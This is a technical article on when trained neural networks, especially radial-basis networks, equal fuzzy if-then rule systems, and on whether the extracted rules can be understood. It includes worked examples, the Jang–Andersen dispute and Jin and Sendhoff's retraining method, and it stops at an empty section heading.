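# Neural networks as fuzzy rule systems: the equivalence results and whether their rules can be understood

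## Fuzzy rules, neural networks and what equivalence means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs come close to those in a collection of examples. A fuzzy rule system is a list of if-then statements, such as "if the room is hot, run the fan fast", whose conditions can be partly true. Engineers use both for prediction, classification and control. Most people can read a short list of rules, but even a few dozen trained weights mean little to a reader, so critics call networks black boxes.

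From 1993 on, several researchers proved that certain trained networks compute exactly the same function as a set of fuzzy rules. In *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black-Boxes*, Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) used such a result to argue that people should stop seeing networks as black boxes. Their conclusion requires the rules to be equivalent to the network and easier to understand than its weights, but a proof can establish only the equivalence.

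### Fuzzy sets and rules

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary. For example, a number is either greater than 6 or not. Many everyday classes have no such boundary, and Zadeh (1965) proposed a mathematics for them in *Fuzzy Sets*. A fuzzy set gives every object a grade of membership from 0 to 1, and the function that assigns the grades is called the set's membership function. For the numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a grade of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a choice precise but subjective, since someone else might choose different grades. The grades are not probabilities, because nothing is random about whether 10 is much greater than 1.

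A fuzzy label is the word or phrase that goes with a fuzzy set, such as "hot" or "much greater than 1". The calculation uses only the membership function, and the label is there for the reader. Kosko (2018) points out in *Additive Fuzzy Systems* that neither the sets nor the rules need to be tied to words.

The two membership functions that matter most for neural networks are the Gaussian and the sigmoidal, both defined in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control* (Jang and Sun, 1995). The Gaussian, exp(−((x − c)/s)²), peaks at 1 when x equals the centre c and falls on either side at a rate set by the width s, so it suits a label like "about 20 degrees". The sigmoidal function, 1/(1 + exp(−a(x − c))), rises from 0 to 1 when a is positive and falls from 1 to 0 when a is negative. Because it stays near 1 at one extreme, it suits labels like "very large" or "very negative". The same S-shaped curve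 is a standard component of neural networks.

A fuzzy rule has the form "if x is A then y is B". The "if" part is the antecedent, the "then" part is the consequent, and each single condition "x is A" is a proposition. Take a controller that sets a fan from one number, the room temperature in degrees Celsius, by two rules:

- If the temperature is cool, then the fan speed is 20 percent.
- If the temperature is hot, then the fan speed is 80 percent.

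Let "cool" have grade 1 up to 18 degrees and fall in a straight line to 0 at 28. Let "hot" climb in a straight line from 0 at 20 degrees to 1 at 30. A room at 25 degrees is then cool to degree 0.3 and hot to degree 0.5. These degrees are the firing strengths of the two rules: how far the current input satisfies each antecedent. Both rules fire, and the controller must still produce one speed. A common method averages the consequents, weighting each by its rule's firing strength:

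(0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 80) / (0.3 + 0.5) = 57.5 percent

At 22 degrees the firing strengths are 0.6 and 0.2, and the fan runs at 35 percent. The two rules set a fan speed for every temperature, and the speed changes without jumps as the temperature changes.

Most rules have several propositions, such as "if the temperature is hot and the air is humid". The system then needs a version of "and" that works on degrees, called a t-norm. Zadeh's paper contains the two usual choices, the minimum and the product. If the room is hot to degree 0.5 and humid to degree 0.8, the minimum gives a firing strength of 0.5 and the product gives 0.4. The choice matters because a proof that a network equals a rule base may work for the product and fail for the minimum.

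### Mamdani, TSK and additive systems

The fan controller has plain numbers as consequents. In a Mamdani system, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, the consequents are fuzzy sets too, as in "then the fan speed is slow". Each rule yields a fuzzy set of speeds, which the system clips or shrinks according to the firing strength. The system then merges these sets into one and reduces the result to a single number, often its centre of gravity. This last step is called defuzzification. Suppose that "slow" and "fast" are sets of equal area with their centres of gravity at 20 and 80 percent. If the system shrinks each set in proportion to its firing strength and adds the two, then at 25 degrees the centre of gravity is again 57.5 percent.

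Takagi-Sugeno-Kang systems, or TSK systems, skip the defuzzification because their consequents are numbers or formulas from the start. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, describe them as much the more popular kind in practice. Write f_k(x) for the firing strength of rule k on the input x = (x_1, …, x_d), and y_k(x) for its consequent. With K rules the output is the weighted average

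y(x) = [f_1(x)·y_1(x) + … + f_K(x)·y_K(x)] / [f_1(x) + … + f_K(x)]

where f_k(x) is usually the product of the membership grades of x_1, …, x_d in the sets that rule k names. The consequent y_k(x) is often a linear formula in the inputs. If every consequent is a constant, as in the fan controller, the system is zero-order.

An additive fuzzy system leaves out the division and outputs the weighted sum, f_1(x)·y_1 + … + f_K(x)·y_K. At 25 degrees this gives a fan speed of 46 percent instead of 57.5. The software company MathWorks lists both the average and the sum as ways to combine the rules of a TSK system. The sum is an odd choice for a fan, since the speed drops whenever both rules fire weakly, but it is how an ordinary neural network computes its output. Kosko uses "additive" differently, for systems that add the fired consequents and then average them, and he counts TSK systems among these.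 Benítez and colleagues mean the plain sum, which is the sense required for the results on sigmoid networks.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Most of the equivalence proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit computes one number from the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. With h sigmoid units the network computes

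y(x) = Σ_j β_j · σ(w_j1·x_1 + … + w_jd·x_d + τ_j), for j = 1, …, h

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The numbers w_j1, …, w_jd are the weights from the inputs to unit j, τ_j shifts the point at which the unit switches on, and β_j is the weight from the unit to the output.

A radial-basis unit responds to distance. It stores a centre c_j, a point in the space of inputs, and its response is greatest when the input lies exactly there:

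y(x) = Σ_j β_j · exp(−‖x − c_j‖² / s_j²), for j = 1, …, h

Here ‖x − c_j‖ is the distance from the input to the centre and s_j sets how quickly the response fades. A normalised version divides this sum by the total response of all the units, just as a TSK system divides by the total firing strength.

Both formulas resemble that of the additive fuzzy system. A hidden unit's response lies between 0 and 1, so it could serve as a firing strength, and β_j could serve as a constant consequent. For example, a sigmoid unit whose only input is the temperature t might compute σ(0.5·t − 12), which is a sigmoidal membership function with its midpoint at 24 degrees. If β_j is 80, the unit amounts to the rule "if the temperature is hot, then 80". With several inputs, the rule is no longer obvious, because a sigmoid unit responds to a weighted sum of all its inputs, such as 0.5 times the temperature plus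 0.2 times the humidity, whereas each proposition in a fuzzy rule concerns only one input.

Extracting rules unit by unit from a trained network means writing one rule for each hidden unit. The rule's firing strength equals the unit's response, and its consequent is the unit's weight to the output. A network with twenty hidden units gives twenty rules, without retraining or the original data. *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data* (2005) defines rule extraction more broadly, as any transformation of a network's architecture and parameters into logical rules of a chosen kind. The motive it gives is that networks combine "a high data fit" with "a low mental fit".

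### Approximate and exact equivalence

Researchers have used the word "equivalent" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that networks and fuzzy systems are both universal approximators. This means that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε greater than 0, each family contains a system F with |F(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the region. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Kosko (1994), in *Fuzzy-Systems as Universal Approximators*, proved it for fuzzy systems that add and average. In his proof, each rule "if x is A then y is B" covers a patch of the plane where f is plotted, and enough small patches cover the whole curve. Castro (1995), who also co-wrote the 1997 paper on black boxes, extended the result to a wide class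 of fuzzy logics and membership functions in *Fuzzy logic controllers are universal approximators*, and offered it as a reason why fuzzy control works so well in practice.

Universal approximation depends little on fuzziness. Kosko says in his 2018 paper that ordinary sets with sharp edges, which make rectangular patches, also approximate continuous functions if there are enough of them. Polynomials approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region too, so by this standard a trained network is as "equivalent" to a polynomial as it is to a rule base.

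A second claim is that each kind of system can approximate the other, which sounds closer to what someone trying to understand a network would want. Buckley, Hayashi and Czogala proved this in *On the equivalence of neural networks and fuzzy expert systems* (1992), and a journal version followed in 1993. They worked with layered networks whose outputs vary continuously with their inputs, and with fuzzy expert systems, which are rule bases that take in and return fuzzy sets. Li and Chen published a similar equivalence result in 2000.

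Hayashi and Buckley (1994), in *Approximations Between Fuzzy Expert Systems and Neural Networks*, show how to write the rules down for a network whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. They choose points w_1, …, w_J spread evenly over the space of inputs, run the network on each, and record the outputs q_1, …, q_J. They then write one rule per point, "if X is A_j then Z is C_j". The fuzzy set A_j is the list of numbers in w_j, read as degrees of membership. If w_j has temperature 0.7 and humidity 0.2, A_j is the set to which position 1 belongs to degree 0.7 and position 2 to degree 0.2. C_j is formed from q_j in the same way. For a new input, the system finds the nearest stored points and averages their outputs. Because the network is continuous, spacing the points closely enough brings the error below any positive ε.

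The resulting system is a lookup table written as fuzzy rules. Hayashi and Buckley acknowledge that their fuzzy sets "have no physical meaning nor do they represent linguistic variables", and they do not suggest replacing networks with such systems.

For the opposite direction, they sample an expert system at closely spaced inputs and train a network to reproduce the samples. The two systems agree at the samples, and if each output changes by less than ε/2 between any input and its nearest sample, they differ by less than ε everywhere. One step is loose, because how fast the network's output changes depends on its weights, which training sets only after the samples are chosen. Cybenko's theorem still ensures that a suitable network exists. In *Approximation Paper*, Buckley extended the idea and concluded that networks, fuzzy expert systems, fuzzy controllers and continuous processes in general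 can all approximate one another, a result too general to reveal much about any one trained network.

Approximating a neural network with fuzzy rules can require a very large number of rules. By the formula above, a network with ten inputs and twenty sigmoid units has 240 adjustable numbers. A lookup table that samples each input at 11 values needs 11^10 rules, about 26 billion. Halving the spacing to reduce the error raises the number to about 17 trillion. Other fuzzy systems can grow in the same way. Wu and colleagues note that a full rule base with p fuzzy sets on each of d inputs has p^d rules. Kosko adds that tuning a fuzzy system with only four input variables is often intractable.

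Placing the rules more cleverly helps, but it cannot remove the problem for functions in general. Tikk, Kóczy and Gedeon, in *A survey on universal approximation and its limits in soft computing techniques*, report that fuzzy controllers with a bounded number of rules are "nowhere dense" in the continuous functions. This means that, for any limit on the number of rules, every continuous function has others arbitrarily close to it that controllers within the limit cannot approximate to arbitrary accuracy. For a particular trained network, an approximation theorem therefore gives a different rule base for each error tolerance, and the number of rules may grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks. The theorem uses only the fact that the network's output is continuous, so the rules need not correspond to its weights or hidden units.

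The strongest claim is that a specific network and a specific, finite rule base give exactly the same output for every input. Wu and colleagues reserve the term "functional equivalence" for this. They write that universal approximation usually takes a very large number of nodes or parameters, which makes it important in theory but of doubtful use in designing real algorithms, whereas functionally equivalent systems implement exactly the same function with relatively few parameters. Benítez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They acknowledge that networks were already known to be universal approximators and were still criticized as black boxes, and they base their answer to that criticism on an "equality" between a class of networks and fuzzy rule systems.

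Exactness and a small number of rules are still not enough to make a network readable, as a theorem by Watkins, which Kosko discusses, makes plain. Let f be any function that is not constant and whose values run between a lowest value m and a highest value M. Define a fuzzy set A by the membership function a(x) = (f(x) − m)/(M − m), and write two rules: "if x is A then M" and "if x is not A then m". The firing strengths are a(x) and 1 − a(x), which sum to 1, so the output is

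a(x)·M + (1 − a(x))·m = m + a(x)·(M − m) = f(x)

Two rules can therefore reproduce any such function exactly, but Kosko notes that this works only if the user already knows f and builds it into the fuzzy sets. If f is a trained network, the resulting two-rule system equals the network at every input and needs only two numbers, m and M, beyond the network's own weights. This system meets the standard of Wu and colleagues but explains nothing, because A could only be labelled "inputs for which the network's output is high".

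An equivalence can help a reader only if we can say what its fuzzy sets mean without running the network, as we can with "about 20 degrees". The equality Jang and Sun proved for radial-basis networks in 1993 at least has the right form, with one rule for each hidden unit and, in each rule, a Gaussian fuzzy set for each input.

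## Jang and Sun's 1993 result for radial-basis networks

Radial-basis networks and fuzzy rules grew out of separate lines of work. Mathematicians used radial-basis functions to fit smooth surfaces to scattered data. As Jang and Sun recount in their 1995 review, Moody and Darken arrived at a similar network by imitating receptive fields, the limited regions of input to which single cells in the cerebral cortex respond. Fuzzy control began with Mamdani's attempt to run a steam engine by rules he obtained from experienced operators.

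In *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, Jang and Sun (1993) showed that the two kinds of model compute the same functions "under some minor restrictions". They presented the result as a way to apply discoveries about one model, such as learning rules, to the other. In *Rule-Base Structure Identification*, Sun (1994) described each fuzzy rule as a localised receptive field.

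### From a unit to a rule

Take a radial-basis unit with centre c = (c_1, …, c_d) and width s. The squared distance in its response is a sum with one term for each input:

‖x − c‖² = (x_1 − c_1)² + … + (x_d − c_d)²

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the response splits into one factor per input:

exp(−‖x − c‖²/s²) = exp(−(x_1 − c_1)²/s²) × … × exp(−(x_d − c_d)²/s²)

Each factor of a unit's response is a Gaussian membership function of one input, and its fuzzy set A_i can be labelled "about c_i". The unit then corresponds to the rule "if x_1 is A_1 and … and x_d is A_d, then y is β", where β is the unit's weight to the output. The product t-norm multiplies the d membership grades, so the rule's firing strength equals the unit's response. A network with h units becomes h rules, and the two systems give the same output for every input if the network combines its units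 in the same way that the fuzzy system combines its rules. Rules can also be translated into units.

Jang and Sun stated five conditions, which Wu and colleagues repeat:

1. The network has as many radial-basis units as the fuzzy system has rules.
2. The consequent of each rule is a constant.
3. The membership functions within a rule are Gaussians of equal width.
4. The t-norm is the product.
5. Both systems take a weighted sum, or both take a weighted average.

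Wu and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian may not be necessary if the membership functions have the same form as the radial function. This does not hold when the t-norm is the product. For example, a unit might have the response 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance from the centre. At a point one step from the centre on each of two inputs, r² is 2, so the response is 1/3. Two membership functions of the same form give 1/2 each, so their product is 1/4 rather than 1/3.

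Other membership functions would not repair the mismatch. Suppose that a unit centred on the origin has the response g(x_1² + x_2²), where g is continuous and g(0) = 1, and that this equals h_1(x_1)·h_2(x_2) everywhere. Setting each input to 0 in turn gives g(x_1²) = h_1(x_1)·h_2(0) and g(x_2²) = h_1(0)·h_2(x_2). Since h_1(0)·h_2(0) = g(0) = 1, multiplying the two equations gives

g(x_1²)·g(x_2²) = h_1(x_1)·h_2(x_2) = g(x_1² + x_2²)

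The only continuous functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, g(u) = e^(−ku), so the unit must be Gaussian. A designer can build units as products of other bell-shaped curves and get matching rules, but the output of those units no longer depends on distance alone.

### A network with two units

Let a network have two inputs and two units of width 1, with centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and output weights 2 and 5. It takes the weighted average. The equivalent rules are:

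- If x_1 is about 0 and x_2 is about 0, then y is 2.
- If x_1 is about 1 and x_2 is about 1, then y is 5.

At the input (0.5, 0) the squared distances to the centres are 0.25 and 1.25, so the units respond with e^(−0.25) = 0.779 and e^(−1.25) = 0.287. The network's output is

(0.779 × 2 + 0.287 × 5) / (0.779 + 0.287) ≈ 2.81

In the first rule, 0.5 is "about 0" to degree 0.779 and 0 is "about 0" to degree 1, so the rule fires at their product, 0.779. In the second, 0.5 is "about 1" to degree 0.779 and 0 is "about 1" to degree 0.368, so the rule fires at 0.287. These firing strengths equal the responses of the network's units, and the output is again 2.81. If the rules used the minimum instead of the product, the second would fire at 0.368 and the output would be 2.96, which no longer matches the network's. If the rules kept the product and both systems used a weighted sum, both would output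 2.99.

### Separate widths and linear consequents

Using the same width for every input suits few real problems. A difference of 0.5 is trivial for a temperature in degrees but large for a humidity between 0 and 1, and a standard unit gives both the same weight. In *Extending the functional equivalence of radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, Hunt, Haas and Murray-Smith (1996) generalised the network to remove the restrictions to equal widths and constant consequents.

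In their network each unit has its own width for each input, so the response is exp(−Σ_i (x_i − c_i)²/s_i²). The exponent is still a sum with one term per input, so the response still factorises into one Gaussian set per input, now with different widths. A unit may also respond to only some of the inputs, which corresponds to a rule with no propositions about the other inputs. The unit's output can be a linear or nonlinear formula instead of a constant. If the first rule in the example above becomes "if x_1 is about 0 and x_2 is about 0, then y is 2 + x_1", its consequent at (0.5, 0) is 2.5 and the system's output rises from 2.81 to 3.17.

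With these changes, the network is equivalent to the TSK system with formulas as consequents, which Hunt and his co-authors call the full Takagi-Sugeno model. The equivalence still requires as many units as rules, Gaussian fuzzy sets, the product t-norm, and the same way of combining the parts in both models.

Steele and Godjevac (1998), in *Radial Basis Function Artificial Neural Networks and Fuzzy Logic*, obtained the separate widths by a change of scale. They wrote each width as s_i = s·λ_i and divided both the input x_i and the centre c_i by λ_i. An ordinary unit of width s then gives the required response to the rescaled inputs. This makes training harder. When the centres and widths are fixed, the output weights can be found by solving linear equations, but the scaling factors are inside the exponential, so finding them requires a method such as gradient descent, which adjusts parameters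 in small steps that reduce the error. In trials on function approximation, the generalised network learned the data in fewer presentations than the standard one. It also learned slightly faster on a mobile robot that had to avoid obstacles, though both networks controlled the robot satisfactorily.

The argument for linear consequents is that they let a network use fewer units. In *Local Model Networks and Local Learning*, Murray-Smith (1994) argued that a constant describes a region so crudely that a standard network needs very many units, especially when there are many inputs. A unit with a linear formula can cover a larger region. Jang and Sun's review cites supporting evidence from Stokbro and colleagues, who predicted a chaotic time series better with linear outputs than with constant ones, using the same number of parameters.

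The generalisation does not cover every radial-basis unit. A standard unit responds equally along circles around its centre, and a separate width for each input stretches the circles into ellipses whose axes are parallel to the input axes. Some networks also use tilted ellipses, which add a term in (x_1 − c_1)(x_2 − c_2) to the exponent. That term does not split into a part for x_1 and a part for x_2, so no rule with one proposition per input can reproduce the unit.

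### The objection about shared fuzzy sets

People who write fuzzy rules by hand normally reuse the same few words. The rules for an air conditioner might include "if the temperature is hot and the humidity is dry" and "if the temperature is hot and the humidity is wet", with "hot" meaning the same in both. In *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998) objected that Jang and Sun's equivalence breaks down for such systems once training begins.

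Their example has two inputs with two Gaussian fuzzy sets each, say hot and cool for temperature, and dry and wet for humidity. The four combinations give four rules with constant consequents, and the system takes their weighted average. Because each set appears in two rules and the widths within a rule must be equal, all four sets must have the same width. Andersen and colleagues consider a shared width unusual, since designers normally choose each set independently, but the system meets all five conditions.

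They then convert it to a network of four units. The centres form a rectangle because the hot-dry and hot-wet units share a temperature coordinate, the hot-dry and cool-dry units share a humidity coordinate, and so on. An ordinary learning algorithm then adjusts the eight centre coordinates and four widths as separate numbers, so the centres drift off the rectangle.

Suppose "hot" started with its centre at 30 degrees, and training moves the hot-dry unit to 33 degrees and the hot-wet unit to 28. If the width is 5 degrees, a temperature of 28 is hot to degree 1 in the rule for wet air and to degree 0.37 in the rule for dry air. Training splits "cool", "dry" and "wet" in two in the same way. The simplest fuzzy system that equals the trained network therefore has four rules and eight fuzzy sets, while the original had four of each. Andersen and colleagues remark that two definitions of "hot"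 for the same input "would generally be considered confusing".

The original fuzzy system has nine adjustable numbers (four centres, one common width and four consequents), while the network has sixteen (eight centre coordinates, four widths and four output weights). Every such fuzzy system can be written as a network, but most settings of the network's sixteen numbers do not correspond to any fuzzy system with four shared sets.

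Andersen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence needs a further condition, that only one rule may use each membership function. They called this the unary dependency restriction and regarded it as a severe limitation, because most fuzzy systems reuse their sets. They therefore proposed a different list of seven conditions. It keeps the equal numbers of units and rules, the constant consequents, the Gaussian sets, the product t-norm and the common way of combining the parts. It drops the requirement of equal widths within a rule and gives each unit a separate width for every input. It also requires the centres to lie on a grid and all units on the same grid line to have the same width for the input that the line fixes.

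In the air-conditioning example, one grid line is the set of points where the temperature is 30 degrees. Training may move the line to 31 degrees or change its width, but the hot-dry and hot-wet units must move together, so both use the same membership function for "hot" even if training changes it. The constrained network has twelve adjustable numbers (four centres, four widths and four consequents), compared with twenty if each unit's centres and widths could vary freely.

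Taken literally, the grid condition excludes no trained network, because any finite set of points lies on a grid if each point can have its own lines. The condition preserves shared labels only if the designer fixes the number of lines before training and the learning algorithm keeps the centres on them. Jang and Sun's 1995 review already contains the calculation this requires. When several units share a parameter, gradient descent adds up the parameter's effects through all of them and makes one adjustment. The temperature coordinate of "hot" would move according to the combined errors of the hot-dry and hot-wet units. A simpler remedy is to place the centres on a grid, fix the widths and fit only the consequents. This leaves the fuzzy sets unchanged but makes the network less flexible.

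### Jang's reply

Jang answered in the same issue of the journal. He wrote that the 1993 paper concerned only "forward calculation", the computation of an output from an input, and that he and Sun had deliberately left out training. Researchers train these models by many methods, from gradient descent to genetic algorithms, and in his view the consequences for any one method follow once the input-output equivalence is clear.

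In his reply, Jang conceded that the original paper used a grid of shared fuzzy sets and that training might break the equivalence for such a system. He proposed replacing the grid with what he called a scatter partition, in which each rule has its own fuzzy sets and covers its own region of the input space. He added that radial-basis networks, fuzzy systems, mixtures of experts and two related statistical methods can all be made equivalent under certain conditions.

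Jang was right about input-output behavior, and the objectors' own example supports him. Before training, their four-rule system shares every fuzzy set between two rules and still equals its network at every input, so functional equivalence does not require limiting each membership function to one rule. After training, the network equals a fuzzy system with eight sets, so it has an equivalent rule base throughout.

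But the reply does not fully answer the complaint. The 1993 abstract listed learning rules first among the things that researchers could transfer between the two models. If someone applies an ordinary network learning rule to a fuzzy system with shared sets, rules that use the same label can end up with different sets for it, as Andersen and colleagues described. Two models can therefore produce equal outputs even if the translation between them does not survive training, and a person who wrote the original rules would care whether it does.

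Jang's scatter partition also makes the rules harder to understand. A network with twenty units and ten inputs gives only twenty rules, but they contain 200 separate fuzzy sets. If the rules shared three sets per input, a reader would need to learn only thirty. A full grid of those shared sets would need 3^10 = 59,049 rules, so the practical alternative is to place twenty rules at selected intersections of the grid. This keeps the numbers of rules and sets small but may fit the data less well.

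### The meaning of the trained rules

Two definitions of "hot" might contain information, since 28 degrees in humid air can feel as hot as 33 degrees in dry air, but Andersen and colleagues assumed they were a defect. A reader could relabel the sets "about 28" and "about 33" and understand them well enough. The rules would then lose their common vocabulary, and neither letter examined how much that matters to someone trying to use them.

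Steele and Godjevac describe a way to give the trained Gaussians word labels again. Godjevac defined reference sets such as "small" and "medium", along with modifiers to adjust them, and gave each Gaussian the label of the reference set it most resembled. Two slightly different Gaussians can then both have the label "small". But the network still computes with the separate Gaussians, and replacing them with the reference set would change its output. Jin and Sendhoff later retrained networks so that different rules used the same sets.

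The consequents are harder to interpret than the sets. Steele and Godjevac warn against reading an output weight as its rule's independent conclusion, because other rules usually fire as well. In the two-unit example, the first rule's consequent is "y is 2", but at that rule's centre, (0, 0), the second rule also fires at e^(−2) = 0.135 and raises the output to 2.36. Steele and Godjevac suggest reporting the network's output at each centre instead, which gives "about 2.36" and "about 4.64". These figures describe the network's behaviour better, but a system that used them as consequents would no longer equal the network.

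Training can make the discrepancy far larger. For example, a network might have one input and two units of width 1, centred at 0 and 0.5, and be trained to output 2 and 5 at those points. The weighted average gives those outputs when the output weights are about −8.6 and 15.6. The corresponding rules are "if x is about 0, then y is −8.6" and "if x is about 0.5, then y is 15.6". Together they are exactly equivalent to the network, but each rule by itself is badly misleading about the network's output at that rule's centre.

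Averaging also changes the region in which a rule matters. With centres (0, 0) and (1, 1), equal widths and consequents 2 and 5, the formula for the weighted average simplifies to

y = 2 + 3·σ(2x_1 + 2x_2 − 2)

where σ is the logistic function. At (−10, −10) neither input is remotely "about 0", and the first rule's firing strength is almost nil. The second rule's is smaller still, so the first receives nearly all the weight and the output is 2. The first rule in fact has more influence there than at its own centre, where its share of the total firing strength is 88 percent. For this network, "y rises from 2 to 5 as x_1 + x_2 passes 1" is a better description than the two fuzzy rules.

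Murray-Smith examined such side effects of averaging in *A Local Model Network Approach to Nonlinear Modelling* (1994). Besides the shift in where a unit has most influence, he identified "reactivation", in which a unit regains influence far from its centre. This can happen when widths differ, because a wider unit fades more slowly than a narrow one and can outweigh it again on its far side. A weighted sum avoids both effects, but Jang and Sun warn in their review that the membership functions can then lose their linguistic meaning unless the firing strengths add up to nearly 1. In the two-unit example, the sum gives 4.25 at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the centres, where the average gives 3.5.

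Linear consequents raise the same difficulty. An engineer would like each formula to describe how the modelled system behaves near the centre of its rule. In *On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models*, Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith (2000) observe that such models are not always easy to interpret, particularly when they come from experimental data. In his conference paper, Murray-Smith traced the problem to fitting all the consequents at once. This minimises the error on the training data, but it can balance large positive and negative weights against one another, and the individual parameters then often don't describe the system's local behaviour.

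His alternative, local learning, fits each consequent separately, giving most weight to the data near that unit's centre. In a one-dimensional test, local learning had a higher mean squared error than fitting all the consequents together, but its consequents better represented the function near each unit. The loss of accuracy can be severe when units overlap heavily. For the network with centres at 0 and 0.5, local learning on the two data points changes the consequents from −8.6 and 15.6 to 3.3 and 3.7, which are within the range of the data. However, the network then outputs 3.48 and 3.52 at the two points, where the data values are 2 and 5.

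## Jin and Sendhoff's retraining of radial-basis networks for readable rules

In 2003 Yaochu Jin and Bernhard Sendhoff accepted Jang and Sun's equivalence but denied that it makes a network readable. They regarded interpretability as the essential difference between a radial-basis network and a fuzzy system. Training usually makes a network's equivalent rules hard to read, even if they were readable at the start. To fix this, they retrained the network with a penalty on unreadable rules.

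Taken literally, Jin and Sendhoff's claim that readability separates fuzzy systems from radial-basis networks is too strong. The two families compute the same functions, and readability depends on the particular parameter values. A fuzzy system with 200 unrelated sets is hard to read, while a network whose Gaussians happen to coincide is easier. But the claim does turn rule extraction into a definite problem, which is to find a network that fits the data and has rules a person can read.

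### Conditions for a readable rule base

The first condition is that the fuzzy sets cover the range of each input. Suppose "cool" and "hot" are Gaussians centred at 10 and 30 degrees, each with a width of 5. A room at 20 degrees has a membership of 0.018 in each set. A system that takes the weighted average of the rules' outputs still produces a fan speed, but neither rule describes such a room.

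The sets must also be distinguishable. Two Gaussians of width 5 centred at 30 and 31 degrees, for example, overlap too much for any ordinary pair of words to distinguish them.

Jin and Sendhoff handle both conditions by requiring the similarity of neighbouring sets to lie between two thresholds. A common measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which divides the area that two membership functions share by the area they cover together. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) describes it along with other measures. The sets at 10 and 30 degrees score 0.002, which is too low, and those at 30 and 31 score 0.80, which is probably too high. The two versions of "hot" from the dispute with Andersen and colleagues, centred at 28 and 33 degrees, score 0.32. The designer's choice of upper threshold determines whether they count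 as one concept or two.

Rules must not contradict each other. A rule base might contain "if the room is hot and the air is dry, then the fan speed is 80 percent" and another rule with the same conditions but a speed of 20 percent. If no other rule fires, the system averages the two and gives 50 percent, which matches neither rule. Rules can also contradict what experts know. Destercke, Guillaume and Charnomordic (2008), in *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares*, learned rules for detecting when a wastewater reactor turns dangerously acidic. Two of the rules predicted this state at a high pH, which made no chemical sense. Each depended on a single sample, which the researchers removed as erroneous.

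Finally, there should be few rules, with few conditions in each. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, in *Knowledge Extraction from Local Function Networks*, extracted 300 rules from a network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. Each rule has a condition on every measurement, which makes 2,400 conditions in all.

Other researchers use similar lists of conditions. Destercke and his co-authors add that each fuzzy set should reach grade 1 somewhere, which a Gaussian always does, and that each input should have at most about seven sets. They call such conditions necessary, but their results show why they are not sufficient. The output in the wastewater problem runs from 0 to 1, yet some of their rules had consequents above 1 or below 0, although every fuzzy set had a sensible label. They had fitted the consequents by least squares, which does not limit their values. They then replaced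 49 different consequents with six values inside the range, which by their estimate reduced accuracy by 15 percent.

### Grouping the sets and penalising the differences

Jin and Sendhoff begin with a trained network and compare its Gaussians one input at a time. For two sets with centres c_1 and c_2 and widths s_1 and s_2, the distance is

d = √((c_1 − c_2)² + (s_1 − s_2)²)

Sets that lie close together form a group, which should end up as a single fuzzy set with a single label. The network then trains again to minimise

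J = E + λΩ

where E is the ordinary training error, Ω measures how far the sets in each group still differ, and λ sets how much that matters. A suitable Ω adds up (c − c̄)² + (s − s̄)² over all the sets, where c̄ and s̄ are the common centre and width of the group to which a set belongs. Gradient descent on J pulls the members of each group towards these common values while it keeps fitting the data.

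A trained network's output can depend heavily on small differences between sets, so replacing each group with its average may not be enough on its own. The network with centres at 0 and 0.5 and consequents of −8.6 and 15.6 outputs 2 and 5 at its two data points. If both centres move to 0.25, the two rules fire equally at every input and the output is 3.5 everywhere.

Retraining lets the other parameters make up for the change. For example, take a fan controller with two rules and a humidity scale on which 0 is dry and 1 is wet:

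- If the temperature is about 28 and the air is wet, then the fan speed is 56.9 percent.
- If the temperature is about 33 and the air is dry, then the fan speed is 83.1 percent.

Suppose the temperature sets have width 5, the humidity sets have width 1, and the system takes the weighted average. It then outputs 60 percent at 28 degrees in wet air and 80 percent at 33 degrees in dry air, matching the two data points. Moving both temperature sets to 30.5 degrees changes these outputs to 63.9 and 76.1 percent. Narrowing the humidity sets to a width of 0.71 then returns the outputs to exactly 60 and 80 percent, with the same consequents.

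The new rules are also shorter. Both now contain the same condition on temperature, which cancels out because it multiplies the top and bottom of the weighted average by the same factor. The rules reduce to "if the air is wet, then 56.9" and "if the air is dry, then 83.1". But the controller's output no longer depends on temperature. At 33 degrees in wet air, a case missing from the data, the old rules gave 70 percent and the new ones give 60.

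Two rules can also merge into one if they end up with the same fuzzy set for every input. In a system that takes the weighted sum, a rule whose consequent is the sum of the two originals replaces the pair exactly. In a system that takes the weighted average, the new rule's consequent is their mean, and its weight must be doubled.

The distance d takes little computation, but it can be misleading. It depends on the units, so a gap of 5 degrees counts as far larger than the whole range of a humidity scale from 0 to 1 unless someone rescales the inputs first. It also ignores overlap. If two Gaussians have the same width and their centres are 0.1 apart, d is 0.1 whether that width is 1, which makes them nearly identical, or 0.01, which means they hardly overlap.

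The penalty's second weakness is that its pull on a set fades as the set approaches the common value. With a finite λ, the members of a group usually remain slightly different. Someone must then either set them equal, which changes the output a little, or accept a label that is only approximately right.

The idea of pulling parameters into clusters came from work on ordinary network weights. Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, added a penalty that favours weights with similar values, and let the positions of the clusters adapt during training. They wanted networks that perform better on new data, and on two problems their penalty worked better than earlier ones. Craven and Shavlik, in *Understanding neural networks via rule extraction pruning*, used the same technique to make logical rules easier to extract. In Jin and Sendhoff's version, each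 cluster is instead a fuzzy set, so a reader can name it.

### The Mackey-Glass test

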